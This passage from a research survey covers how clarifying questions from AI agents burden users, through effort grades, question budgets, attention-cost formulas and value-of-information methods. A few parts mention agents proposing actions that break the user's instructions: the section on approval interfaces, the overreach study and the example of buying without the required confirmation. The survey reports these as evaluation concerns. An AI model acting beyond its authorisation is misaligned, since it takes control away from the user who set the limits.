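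During PPP training on function localization, the number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the additional questions were low effort. Medium-effort questions increased at first and then decreased. When Sun and colleagues left out the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

Training only on tasks with missing information, as Trinh and colleagues did, might teach a model to ask every time. Sun and colleagues included the precise version of each task along with twelve vague versions. After training, their model asked questions in nearly every localization session with a vague request but seldom when the request was precise.

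The skill also carried over to full software repairs, which the model hadn't been trained on. On 100 vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per session, up from 0.1. Even if the extra questions caused the whole gain, each added only about 4 percentage points on average. On precise requests, the success rate fell from about 56% to 53%.

### When the simulated user grades its own effort

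The simulated user that gives these grades always has the precise description and never has to search through code. A real user who reported a bug three weeks ago may have forgotten the steps and might need to check their notes to answer a "low-effort" question, while the programmer who wrote the code might answer a "high-effort" question from memory.

The grades also depend on which model simulates the user. When Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five simulators, its task score on function localization stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but the share of low-effort sessions ranged from 74.9% with GPT-4o to 89.5% with GPT-5. They consider the variation small, which is fair for the task score, but the spread of nearly 15 points in effort is almost half of the 32-point improvement from training.

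A further study with 33 people who had programming experience covered 100 software tasks with each of three agents: GPT-5, the original Seed model and the PPP-trained model. Participants answered the agent's questions, requested any changes they wanted, and filled in a questionnaire at the end. They rated the PPP model 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. They judged the number of questions about right in 79% of the PPP model's sessions, and more often complained that the other two asked too few.

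The study shows that people preferred the trained model to the original, but it supports the effort grades less strongly. Participants reported more high-effort questions from the PPP model than from the others, although such questions had been negligible in the simulation. This was partly because the PPP model asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others. Sun and colleagues also attribute part of the difference to the gap between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained that the questions were generic or excessive, or that the agent kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

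Participants could also see the full bug report and the accepted fix on their screens, so they had many of the answers in front of them, much like the simulated user. An ordinary user who only half remembers a bug would probably have to work harder to answer. The questionnaire covered whole sessions, so it can't show whether people would agree with the simulator about any particular question.

Many of the same researchers later tested simulated users more directly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulated customer's place in 165 airline and retail tasks. Afterwards, people rated the conversation on several points, including how many questions the agent asked and how much effort they took to answer. Overall, simulators gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's overall score was too high by 18% of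 the rating scale. Simulators also tended to give all their information at the start, which leaves an agent less to ask about than a real customer would.

A model might judge effort better if it tried the task first. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic TLX* with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales, such as mental demand, effort and frustration. They had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to forecast the ratings. The forecasts were best when the model imagined itself as a person and carried out the task. In the chatbot task, they correlated with people's average ratings at up to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

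But the model consistently underestimated the workload of the email and chatbot tasks, the two most like answering an agent's questions. Its predictions also differed from people's ratings on what made a task harder. In the email task, people reported somewhat more workload when they had to gather more details than when they had to read cluttered text, and the model predicted the reverse. Kuo and colleagues could bring the forecasts closer to people's ratings with a simple statistical correction, but that correction requires ratings from people. A simulator's grades may be good enough to steer training away from the worst questions, but they aren't a reliable way to convert a question's workload into minutes or money.

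### Effort that people report

Two studies from 2026 measured effort directly, by asking people to approve or reject an agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that violated the user's instructions. In one example, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a harmless-looking file that it built from the raw invoices. Participants completed the NASA questionnaire at the end.

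| What the approval request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

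The short description was the easiest request to answer and gave the least protection. The full log took about 22 seconds longer per decision and reduced the rate of unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. If we treat the median times as averages, avoiding each unsafe approval took a little over three minutes of extra reviewing. But half of the actions in the study were unsafe. If only one in 100 were, and people behaved the same way, avoiding each unsafe approval would take about two and three-quarter hours of extra reviewing.

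Organizing the same facts around the consequence saved about 5 seconds per decision but made little difference to the workload score, so time and felt effort don't always change together. This layout also appeared safer than the log, by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The study had only 20 people per interface, so it gives stronger evidence that reading more takes more effort than it does that any one layout is best.

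UserVille's classes probably wouldn't distinguish between these interfaces. The user's original instructions determine the right answer in every case, so each request would look low effort. A fixed penalty per interruption wouldn't distinguish between them either, since everyone answered 12 requests.

The number of requests varied between groups in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action. In another, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

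| Who decided | Requests per person | Total time | Time per request | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 142 s | 7.9 s | 59.6% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 12.0 s | 53.9% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 129 s | 9.0 s | 39.6% |

The rules cut the number of requests by 39%, but total time was only 9% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Setting the rules took about half a minute, and each remaining request took slightly longer. The model's screening removed 44% of the requests but reduced time by only 16%, probably because it removed the easy decisions. An evaluation that counted every request as the same amount of work would overstate how much work either system saved.

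Participants' ratings didn't clearly show that the rules reduced effort either. They rated how far they agreed that the process "felt like hard work", and the group with rules didn't differ reliably from either of the others. The groups were small, so this doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The setup time would also matter less over several days, since people would set the rules only once. But people may also pay less attention to each request over time, which neither study could measure well in a single short session.

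### When the user has to notice what is missing

An agent can also burden users without asking them anything, by leaving them to notice what information it lacks. *π-BENCH* (2026) measures this in 100 tasks for simulated professionals, such as a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each task has hidden requirements, each of which gets one of three labels. A requirement is "completed" if the agent meets it without being told, "inferred" if the agent asks a focused question and the user supplies the answer, and "provided" if the user has to bring it up unasked. The proactivity score is the share of requirements that are completed or inferred, which differs from UserVille's definition.

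The benchmark reports the number of turns separately, because an extra turn may come from a useful question or from a user correcting an omission. Kimi K2.5 needed the most turns and had the lowest proactivity score, 43%, but met 62% of the checklist items for the finished work. GPT-5.4 scored 67% on proactivity and met only slightly more of the checklist items, 66%. Kimi's users had to supply far more of the missing requirements themselves to get a similar result. In one group of legal tasks, models also scored much higher on the finished work, averaging 84%, than on proactivity, where they averaged 38%. They could often draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up steps.

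An agent can avoid some of this burden without asking more questions. When the researchers removed earlier sessions that contained relevant information, the proactivity score fell by an average of 9.5 points, while the score for the finished work fell by only 2.5. The agents could still do much of the work, but users had to repeat what they had already explained.

The proactivity score gives equal credit for meeting a requirement unaided and for asking about it. An agent that finds five preferences in old files scores the same as one that interrupts the user five times to ask for them. The turn count would be higher for the second agent, but it would also rise if an agent asked nothing and the user had to volunteer the five preferences one at a time.

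## Question budgets and a combined charge for user attention

A question budget limits in advance how many times the agent may interrupt the user in one task, whereas counts, grades and effort ratings are applied to questions the agent has already asked. Someone who hands over a shopping list and says "you can ring me twice" has set a budget of two.

If an evaluation deducts 3 points for every question, the agent should ask whenever it expects the answer to add more than 3 points. A budget of three questions instead allows three without any deduction and rules out a fourth, however much depends on it. Under a budget, the agent's only reason to hold back a trivial question is that it might need the slot for a better one later, and this reason disappears as the task nears its end.

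*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) similarly caps the number of flaws an agent may list when reviewing a design proposal for open-source software. The score depends on how many of the flaws found by expert reviewers appear in the agent's list. If the experts found 10, the agent may list up to 13. An agent that lists 13 and gets five right scores 5 out of 10, with no deduction for the eight wrong entries.

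The choice between limited and unlimited questions predates language-model agents. *Human-Assisted Graph Search* (2011) considered programs that ask people questions to narrow down a set of categories. The program either narrows the candidates as far as it can within a limit or, with no limit, finds the exact target in as few questions as possible. The limited version suits a search engine, because a user can browse a shortlist. It suits an agent less well, because an agent that runs out of questions still has to choose one item, such as which carton to put in the basket.

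Researchers can also combine a limit with a charge. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) allows ten clarifying questions per task and charges for long messages. In its main tests, the charge starts at 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user.

### Eight models with one to three questions

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of question budgets. They used 382 customer-service tasks in four domains: retail, airline, telecom and their simulated shop from the milk example. Eight models attempted each task three times under each condition.

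The researchers made the simulated users more reserved than those in the original benchmarks. A customer opens with one short sentence, such as a request to change a reservation, and then gives only the facts the agent asks for. If the agent writes "I still need the reservation code", the customer replies "Okay, what do you need from me?", because the agent hasn't asked a question.

Zhang and colleagues limited agents to one, two or three optional requests and stated the limit in the agents' instructions. Once an agent reached its limit, the software blocked further optional requests and instructed it to continue with reasonable defaults. They compared these runs with no-ask runs, which allowed no optional requests, and with runs that had no limit. Agents with no limit sent an average of 2.84 optional requests per session.

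The limit applies to messages, and agents bundled requests a little more often under a budget of one. Of their optional messages, 64% contained several requests, compared with 53% without a limit. The number of separate requests still fell by 68%, almost as much as the number of messages (70%).

Company rules required many exchanges, which didn't count against the budget. With a budget of one, the customer still received about four and a half requests per session, compared with a little over six without a limit.

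### What each question costs

Zhang and colleagues also charged for each optional message according to its content. A language model rates how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and how much the agent needs the answer, from 0 to 10. The user-attention cost of the message is

cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

The 1 is the charge for interrupting the user at all. The next term charges up to 1 for reading effort, which depends on things like jargon, length and bundled requests. The last term charges up to 1 for asking an avoidable question. A question has high value only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply or the outcome, so it can't mark a question down in hindsight.

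Two equally readable questions, each rated 16 out of 20, would both have an effort charge of 0.2. One asks the shopper to confirm that they want milk and has a value of 1, so its total charge is 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. The other asks whether they avoid lactose and has a value of 9, so its total charge is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3.

The shopper can answer either question in a second or two, so the difference of 0.8 is closer to a penalty for annoyance than a measure of time. The cost also ignores when the message arrives. It always lies between 1 and 3, so the worst possible question counts as much as three perfect ones.

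### What people found tiring

To see whether people feel the difference, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of transcripts. For each pair, the annotators chose which conversation seemed more tiring overall and which had more burdensome questions. They didn't know which model had produced a transcript, what it had cost or whether the task had succeeded.

In 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. Annotators rated that conversation's questions as more burdensome in 91% of their answers, but rated the conversation as more tiring overall in only 62.5%. In the other 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, and annotators rated the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of answers, excluding ties.

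Nearly all of that agreement came from the value ratings. On the equal-count pairs, value alone predicted the more tiring conversation 74% of the time. Reading effort alone and the number of words in the questions each predicted it 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Reading effort may still matter, because the paired conversations hardly differed in it. The typical gap was 0.1 cost units for reading effort and 0.7 for value.

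This is fairly good evidence that needless questions are more irritating than useful ones, but it comes from two people reading conversations they weren't part of. All the pairs came from two models, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.4, and the researchers picked equal-count pairs with a cost gap of at least half a unit, which made agreement easier. Because the annotators only ranked conversations, their answers support charging more for the milk question than for the lactose question, but don't show that 2.1 and 1.3 are the right amounts.

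### What budgets save and lose

The table gives averages over all eight models and four domains, with task reward on a scale from 0 to 100. "Gain from asking" is the task reward minus the reward in the no-ask runs.

| Budget | Task reward | Attention cost per session | Cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 49.4 | 4.4 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.8 | 36% | 94% | 80% |
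| Two | 45.4 | 2.1 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| One | 42.3 | 1.2 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| None | 35.4 | 0 | 100% | 72% | 0% |

Agents limited to one question kept 86% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but agents that couldn't ask anything kept 72%, because many tasks need no optional question or have details that an agent can guess. Unlimited questions raised the reward by 14 points, and a budget of one question lost half of that gain. Zhang and colleagues report both percentages, and the last column is the better guide to what the user loses under a budget.

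The savings also shrink when the compulsory exchanges are counted. If each is charged one unit, question budgets of one, two and three reduce the charge by 38%, 27% and 17%, respectively.

Softer methods did little to reduce questions. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%, and the researchers' adaptation of a filter based on value of information didn't reduce it at all. A hard limit guarantees that the agent stops, but in the shop, a budget of three raised the attention cost by 10%. Agents there had been sending only 1.28 optional messages per session. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to telling the agents about the budget, which some models seem to have treated as encouragement to send more.

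### The break-even price

A budget is worth having if the user values the attention it saves more than the reward it gives up. Zhang and colleagues express this as

utility = task reward − price × attention cost

where the price is the number of reward points the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The price differs from user to user and nobody knows it in advance, so the researchers calculate the break-even price, at which two policies are equally good.

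Going from a budget of three questions to unlimited asking adds 2.8 points of reward and about 1.6 units of cost, or roughly 1.8 points per unit. A user who would give up more than that to avoid one unit of cost is better off with the budget. An average question adds about 1.6 units, so the threshold is roughly 3 points per question.

The averages in the table also give the best choice at other prices:

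- Below about 1.7 points per unit, unlimited asking comes out best.
- From there to about 3.3 points, the best budget is two questions.
- From 3.3 to about 5.8 points, it is one question.
- Above 5.8 points, the agent should never ask an optional question.

A budget of three is never quite the best, though it comes very close around 1.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues also report yield, which is the gain from asking divided by the attention cost. Yield is 14.0 ÷ 4.4 = 3.2 points per unit with unlimited asking, 3.9 with a budget of three, and 5.8 with a budget of one. Like gain per question, it favors stopping early, so it is highest with a budget of one, even though that budget loses half the benefit. Yield is more useful for comparing models than for choosing a limit.

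### Better askers should get more questions

The models differed widely in how much they gained from the user's attention. The last column shows the budget of one or more questions that gives each model the highest utility if the user would give up 3 points to avoid using one unit of attention.

| Model | Reward without asking | Reward with unlimited asking | Yield, unlimited | Best budget at 3 points per unit |
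|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 7.3 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 3.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Skill at asking is distinct from general ability. Grok-4.3 earned the second-highest reward when it didn't ask, but came sixth in yield. Asking more often didn't help much. In the telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 optional messages per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points with 1.6 messages.

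Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that ask well should get larger budgets. In the telecom results, for example, raising GPT-6-Astra's budget from one question to two added about 13 points of reward and used 0.7 more units of attention, a charge of just over 2 points at 3 points per unit. Raising GPT-4.1's budget from one to three tripled the attention it used but left its reward at about 25.

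However, giving each model its own best budget improved average utility by only 0.9 points over a common budget of two questions. The smallest budget compared was also one question, not zero. At 3 points per unit, GPT-4.1 and Grok-4.3 would both have scored higher in the no-ask runs than with any of these budgets, so their best number of optional questions was zero.

The yields depend partly on the judge, an OpenAI model, which rated messages from OpenAI's models as somewhat more readable than the human annotators did. This could explain small differences between models, but not a gap as large as the one in the telecom tasks.

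A ranking made at one budget may not hold at another. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models ask one, two or three clarifying questions about 518 vague web searches, then measured how much of the reference answer the search recovered. GPT-5.2 did best with one question, while ERNIE-4.5-Turbo-128K, a Baidu model, did best with three. Models had to ask the full number of questions, so they couldn't do better by stopping early. Many used questions to ask which region the user meant, which the simulated user often couldn't answer.

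### Reviewing questions before sending them

An agent with a question budget can still use its only question to ask about something the user has already said. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested what they call memory-guided review. Whenever the agent drafts an optional question, the same model reviews it in a separate step and approves it, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it. The model checks the draft against a memory that holds the user's replies word for word, a running summary of the task, and links to the evidence for each entry.

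With the same budgets, review cut the attention cost by a further 12.7% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. Most of that reduction in attention cost came from asking fewer questions. Review removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or below and only 5% of those with a value of 8 or above.

Without the memory, review removed good and bad questions at about the same rate and earned 0.7 points less reward than a plain budget with the same attention cost. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra often asked for a phone number that the customer had already given. Repeats made up 36% of its questions about phone lines when it reviewed them without the memory, and 1% when it had the customer's exact words.

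Even with memory, though, review had no detectable advantage in reward over a plain budget that used the same amount of user attention. Its reward was 0.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher. The original judge did rate its questions as better. With Grok-4.6 as the judge, the improvement in question value was small and uncertain, but Grok-4.6 agreed with the human annotators less often than the original judge did.

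### Questions the agent never asks

The judge can rate only the questions an agent sends, so its ratings, like precision, don't reflect questions the agent should have asked but didn't.

In the shop, Zhang and colleagues removed an average of 7.1 requirements from each request, which let them measure how many of the missing requirements the agents learned. Agents with unlimited questions learned only 31%. Agents with budgets learned 28%, and those with memory-guided review learned 23%, although the review had raised the judged value of their questions. Under-asking, which the attention cost does not measure, was a much bigger problem in these tasks than over-asking.

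When a product page listed the available waist sizes, the reviewer often wrongly treated the shopper's size as known and blocked the question about which size the shopper wanted. As a result, 27% of shopping sessions contained no questions, compared with 11% under a plain budget.

The researchers then required the reviewer to justify each block by pointing to an earlier answer, naming a tool that would give the answer, or explaining why no answer could change the purchase. In a test with three GPT models, this rule raised the share of requirements learned from 28% to 33% and the reward from 40.0 to 45.2. But it appeared to lower the reward in the retail development tasks by about 9 points, with a wide margin of error, so the researchers used it only in the shop.

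### Research tasks

Budgets also helped users less in a second kind of task. Zhang and colleagues adapted 559 difficult research questions so that the user held back between 2 and 20 clues. Five models searched a fixed set of documents, with budgets of one to eight questions. On average, budgets cut the attention cost by 16% but lowered the reward from 32.7 to 29.6.

This is about 7 points of reward lost for each unit of attention saved, compared with about 2 in customer service. A user willing to lose 3 points to save a unit is better off with a question budget in customer service and unlimited questions here. One likely reason for the difference is that a general request for more details revealed only one clue at a time here. In the shop, a single message could collect several requirements, so limiting messages reduced reward less.

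### When the simulated user says more

How much a question budget hurts performance also depends on how talkative the simulated user is. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the benchmarks' original instructions, under which customers volunteer more information. They tested two models on 60 tasks from the retail, airline and telecom domains, with two attempts at each task.

With the reserved customers, limiting GPT-6-Astra to one question lowered its reward from 78 to 58. With the more talkative ones, the reward fell only from 88 to 86. Adding memory-guided review to the one-question budget raised the reward by 11.7 points with reserved customers and lowered it by 2.5 with talkative ones. Sixty tasks is a small sample, but the difference between a 20-point loss and a 2.5-point loss is too large to dismiss. The same budget could seem harmful or almost harmless, depending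 on a page of instructions to the simulated user.

Zhang and colleagues say that nobody knows which version is more realistic and recommend testing with both. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to reveal more at the start than people do, which suggests that the original instructions understate how much budgets hurt an agent's performance. But few real customers would hear "I still need the reservation code" and wait for a direct question before giving it, so the reserved version may overstate the effect.

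*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same benchmark. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction wouldn't fix the scores. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. It measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions, so a high score doesn't show that those instructions are realistic.

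Reserved users are still useful in training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that if a simulated user reveals the goal even when asked a generic question, a model can earn its reward without learning to ask good questions. They trained a small model with a simulated user who answers only specific, relevant questions. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2, and the agent it was helping completed 17.8% of tasks instead of 14.9%.

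### One cap for unequal tasks

Suppose an agent has two orders to place. The first leaves out five details that only the user knows, and the second leaves out nothing. The agent needs an average of two and a half questions per order, so a budget of three per order looks generous.

If the agent asks about one detail at a time, it has to guess two of the five details in the first order. With three options for each, it gets both right one time in nine. In the second order, it can ask three pointless questions without losing any points. The same cap therefore makes the agent ask too little in the first order and lets it ask too much in the second. If each question instead deducted 3 points from the 100 given for a correct order, an agent that asked only what it needed to would score 85 on the first order and 100 on the second. Three pointless questions would reduce the second score to 91.

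The four customer-service domains show a milder version of this, and no single budget suits all four. In the shop domain, a budget of one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, but it kept only 35% in retail, 34% in telecom and 20% in the airline tasks, where the estimate is very uncertain.

An evaluator could fit the cap to each task instead. Hamblin and colleagues set it at 1.25 times the number of known gaps, rounded up, which would allow seven questions for the first order and none for the second. That works in a benchmark, where the researchers planted the gaps and can count them, but a user who has forgotten to mention five things can't set a budget of seven. An agent that knows the cap can also infer roughly how many details are missing. If the budget is zero, it can infer that the order is complete, and whether it can recognize this without the hint is part of what the test was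 supposed to measure.

A shared budget would avoid giving that hint. Six questions across both orders would cover all five gaps if the agent uses no more than one on the complete order. But if that order comes first, the agent has to save questions for an order it hasn't seen yet.

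## Subtracting the cost of asking from task success

With a price per interruption, the agent may ask as often as it likes, and the evaluator subtracts the same amount each time:

cost-weighted success = task reward − price × number of interruptions

The price of an interruption is the task reward the user would give up to avoid it. If a correct order earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a price of 0.05 means that a shopper would accept a drop in the agent's success rate from 80% to 75% in exchange for one fewer message per order.

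Suppose one shopping agent gets 80% of orders right with one question each, and another gets 90% right with four. At a price of 0.02 per question, the second agent scores higher, 0.82 to 0.78. At 0.05, the first scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. They tie at about 0.033. The ranking therefore depends on the assumed price. Zhang and colleagues use three reward points per unit of attention cost and call that price an illustration.

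The score also depends on what the task reward checks. Suppose a user tells an agent to get approval before buying a product if its price has gone up. The price has risen, but the agent buys the product without asking. If the user would have approved anyway, the agent could earn the full reward with no deduction for interruptions, and so get the highest possible score despite ignoring the instruction. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, prevents this by testing for the confirmation as well as the purchase.

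### Several costs in one number

A single price per question combines several costs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent with several tasks and limited human attention. The model has separate charges for notifying the person, the time they spend answering, each search the agent makes, and each period a task stays unfinished. The last charge is higher for urgent tasks, such as a supplier decision that holds up a purchase. If the agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, the agent is charged only for the notification. With a single price, the withdrawn question would cost as much as an answered one.

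Instead of subtracting a penalty for each question, evaluators can multiply the score by a number below 1. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, tested simulated household robots on requests such as "Find a laptop" in homes with several laptops. A successful robot starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 0.90 for each "Is this the one?", by 0.85 for asking which room to search, by 0.83 for asking what the laptop looks like, and by 0.79 for asking for directions. A robot that asks for directions once and confirms once ends with 0.71.

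A failed search scores 0 however many questions the robot asked, whereas subtracting a penalty for each question would push the score below 0. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how well the robot navigates by itself, so they based each question's penalty on how much that kind of information narrows the search, rather than on the effort of answering. A person might find "Is this the one?" just as disruptive as "Which way should I go?", but the second question lowers the robot's score about twice as much.

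### Working out what an answer is worth

An agent that knows the price can also use it to decide whether to ask a particular question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this idea from decision theory into a procedure for language models. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It also needs a utility for each action under each possibility. It then calculates:

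- **Value of acting now:** the expected utility of the best action under its current beliefs.
- **Value after asking:** the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer.
- **Value of information:** the value after asking minus the value of acting now.
- **Net value:** the value of information minus the price of the question.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

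Take a shopping agent that can buy ordinary or lactose-free milk. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the shopper wants ordinary milk, and the right carton is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If it acts now, it should buy ordinary milk, for an expected value of 0.7. If it asks "Do you avoid lactose?", it will buy the right carton whatever the answer is:

value after asking = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

The value of information is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. At a price of 0.05 the net value is 0.25, so the agent should ask. It should stop asking only if the price rises above 0.3.

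Now suppose it could instead ask whether the milk is for cooking. The shopper is equally likely to say yes or no. A yes would raise the probability of ordinary milk to 80%, and a no would lower it to 60%. The agent would buy ordinary milk in both cases:

value after asking = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

The agent would learn something about the shopper by asking this question, but the question's value is 0 because no answer would change the purchase. A method that selects questions by how much they reduce uncertainty could still select it.

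But a request can be valuable without revealing a preference. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorization among the things an answer can change. If the agent is certain which carton the shopper wants but may not spend money without approval, a yes to "Shall I order it?" allows it to place the order.

The calculation also changes if the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* accounts for this possibility in the value of acting. Suppose the shopper sees the basket before paying and can swap a wrong carton at a cost of 0.1. Acting on the guess then costs 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 on average, less than the 0.05 for asking. In that paper's question-answering test, the agent often concluded that asking was no better than answering and being corrected.

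### Animals, diagnoses, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities themselves and predict how the user would answer each candidate question. They tested the method on four tasks:

- In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent identifies one of 100 animals. A correct guess is worth 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it uses real doctor-patient conversations to identify one of 15 diseases. A correct diagnosis is worth 10.
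- In flight booking, it sees a traveler's choices in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new flights they would prefer.
- In an online shop, it gets a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt", and earns up to 1 for the match between its purchase and the right product.

The method was compared with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. The main tests deducted 0.01 or 0.05 per question. A further test with Gemini combined the animal and medical tasks and tried deductions up to 0.20. The published scores are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 points.

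| Price per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with a lead of up to 1.36 points. The comparison favored the alternatives, because the researchers picked the alternatives' best setting for each price after seeing the results. But the method lost at the two highest prices, where knowing when to stop asking matters most. An agent that correctly weighed each question against a price of 0.20 would do at least as well as one that never asks.

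The count of 18 must also include small losses as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a price of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 on the combined game, but always using the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. In the shop at a price of 0.05, the method scored 0.52 with GPT-4.1, while buying without asking scored 0.54. The largest lead is also uncertain, because a second table of results for Gemini, with the same game and price, shows the method ahead by only 0.26 points (4.05 to 3.79).

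The flight-booking results support the method more clearly. With a penalty for asking of 0.01, GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 and asked 1.5 questions on average, while the best alternatives asked three or four questions to score 0.32.

### Looking one question ahead

The method may have trouble at high prices partly because it considers only one question at a time. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right 1% of the time. The best yes-or-no question halves the list and raises this to 2%, so its value is only 0.01. At a price of 0.05 per question, an agent with accurate estimates would stop before asking anything. But seven good questions can identify the animal, for a gain of 0.99 at a total cost of 0.35.

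In practice the agents did ask, because they overestimated what early questions were worth. In one published game, the agent valued the question "Is the animal a mammal?" at 0.26 when its listed confidence in its best guess was 5%. A yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance of a correct guess, so the question was worth no more than 0.05, or 0.10 if the agent allowed for "maybe" as a third answer. This error got the agent to start asking, but similar errors later in a game would keep it asking for too long. Such overestimates may also explain why GPT-4.1 asked almost as many questions when the price rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Its average fell from 11.8 to 11.5 questions per animal, and from 8.1 to 8.0 per diagnosis.

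Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diagnoses, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

### Who chooses the numbers

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but they still had to choose the utilities and the price of a question. At a price of 0.05, each question subtracts one-twentieth of the value of a correct animal guess, or one two-hundredth of the value of a correct diagnosis. They show the effect in two example games. In the animal game, the agent settled on the right answer after eight questions, when a rule requiring 90% confidence would have continued to 17. In the medical game, that rule would have stopped at nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the agent continued to 13 and got it right.

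These examples show that the method can account for the stakes when someone supplies them. A benchmark designer can declare that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal, but an agent working for a real user has to estimate how much a wrong action would hurt, and a poor estimate would distort every later decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* lets the user set the penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving wrong actions. The user is the right person to set them, although most people would struggle to put a number on reading a question.

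The method in that paper, REVOIR, satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences in household planning. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR beat an agent that always asked by about 6 points. Asking fewer questions can't by itself provide more information, so some of that lead probably came from choosing better questions or making better plans.

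### Measuring regret

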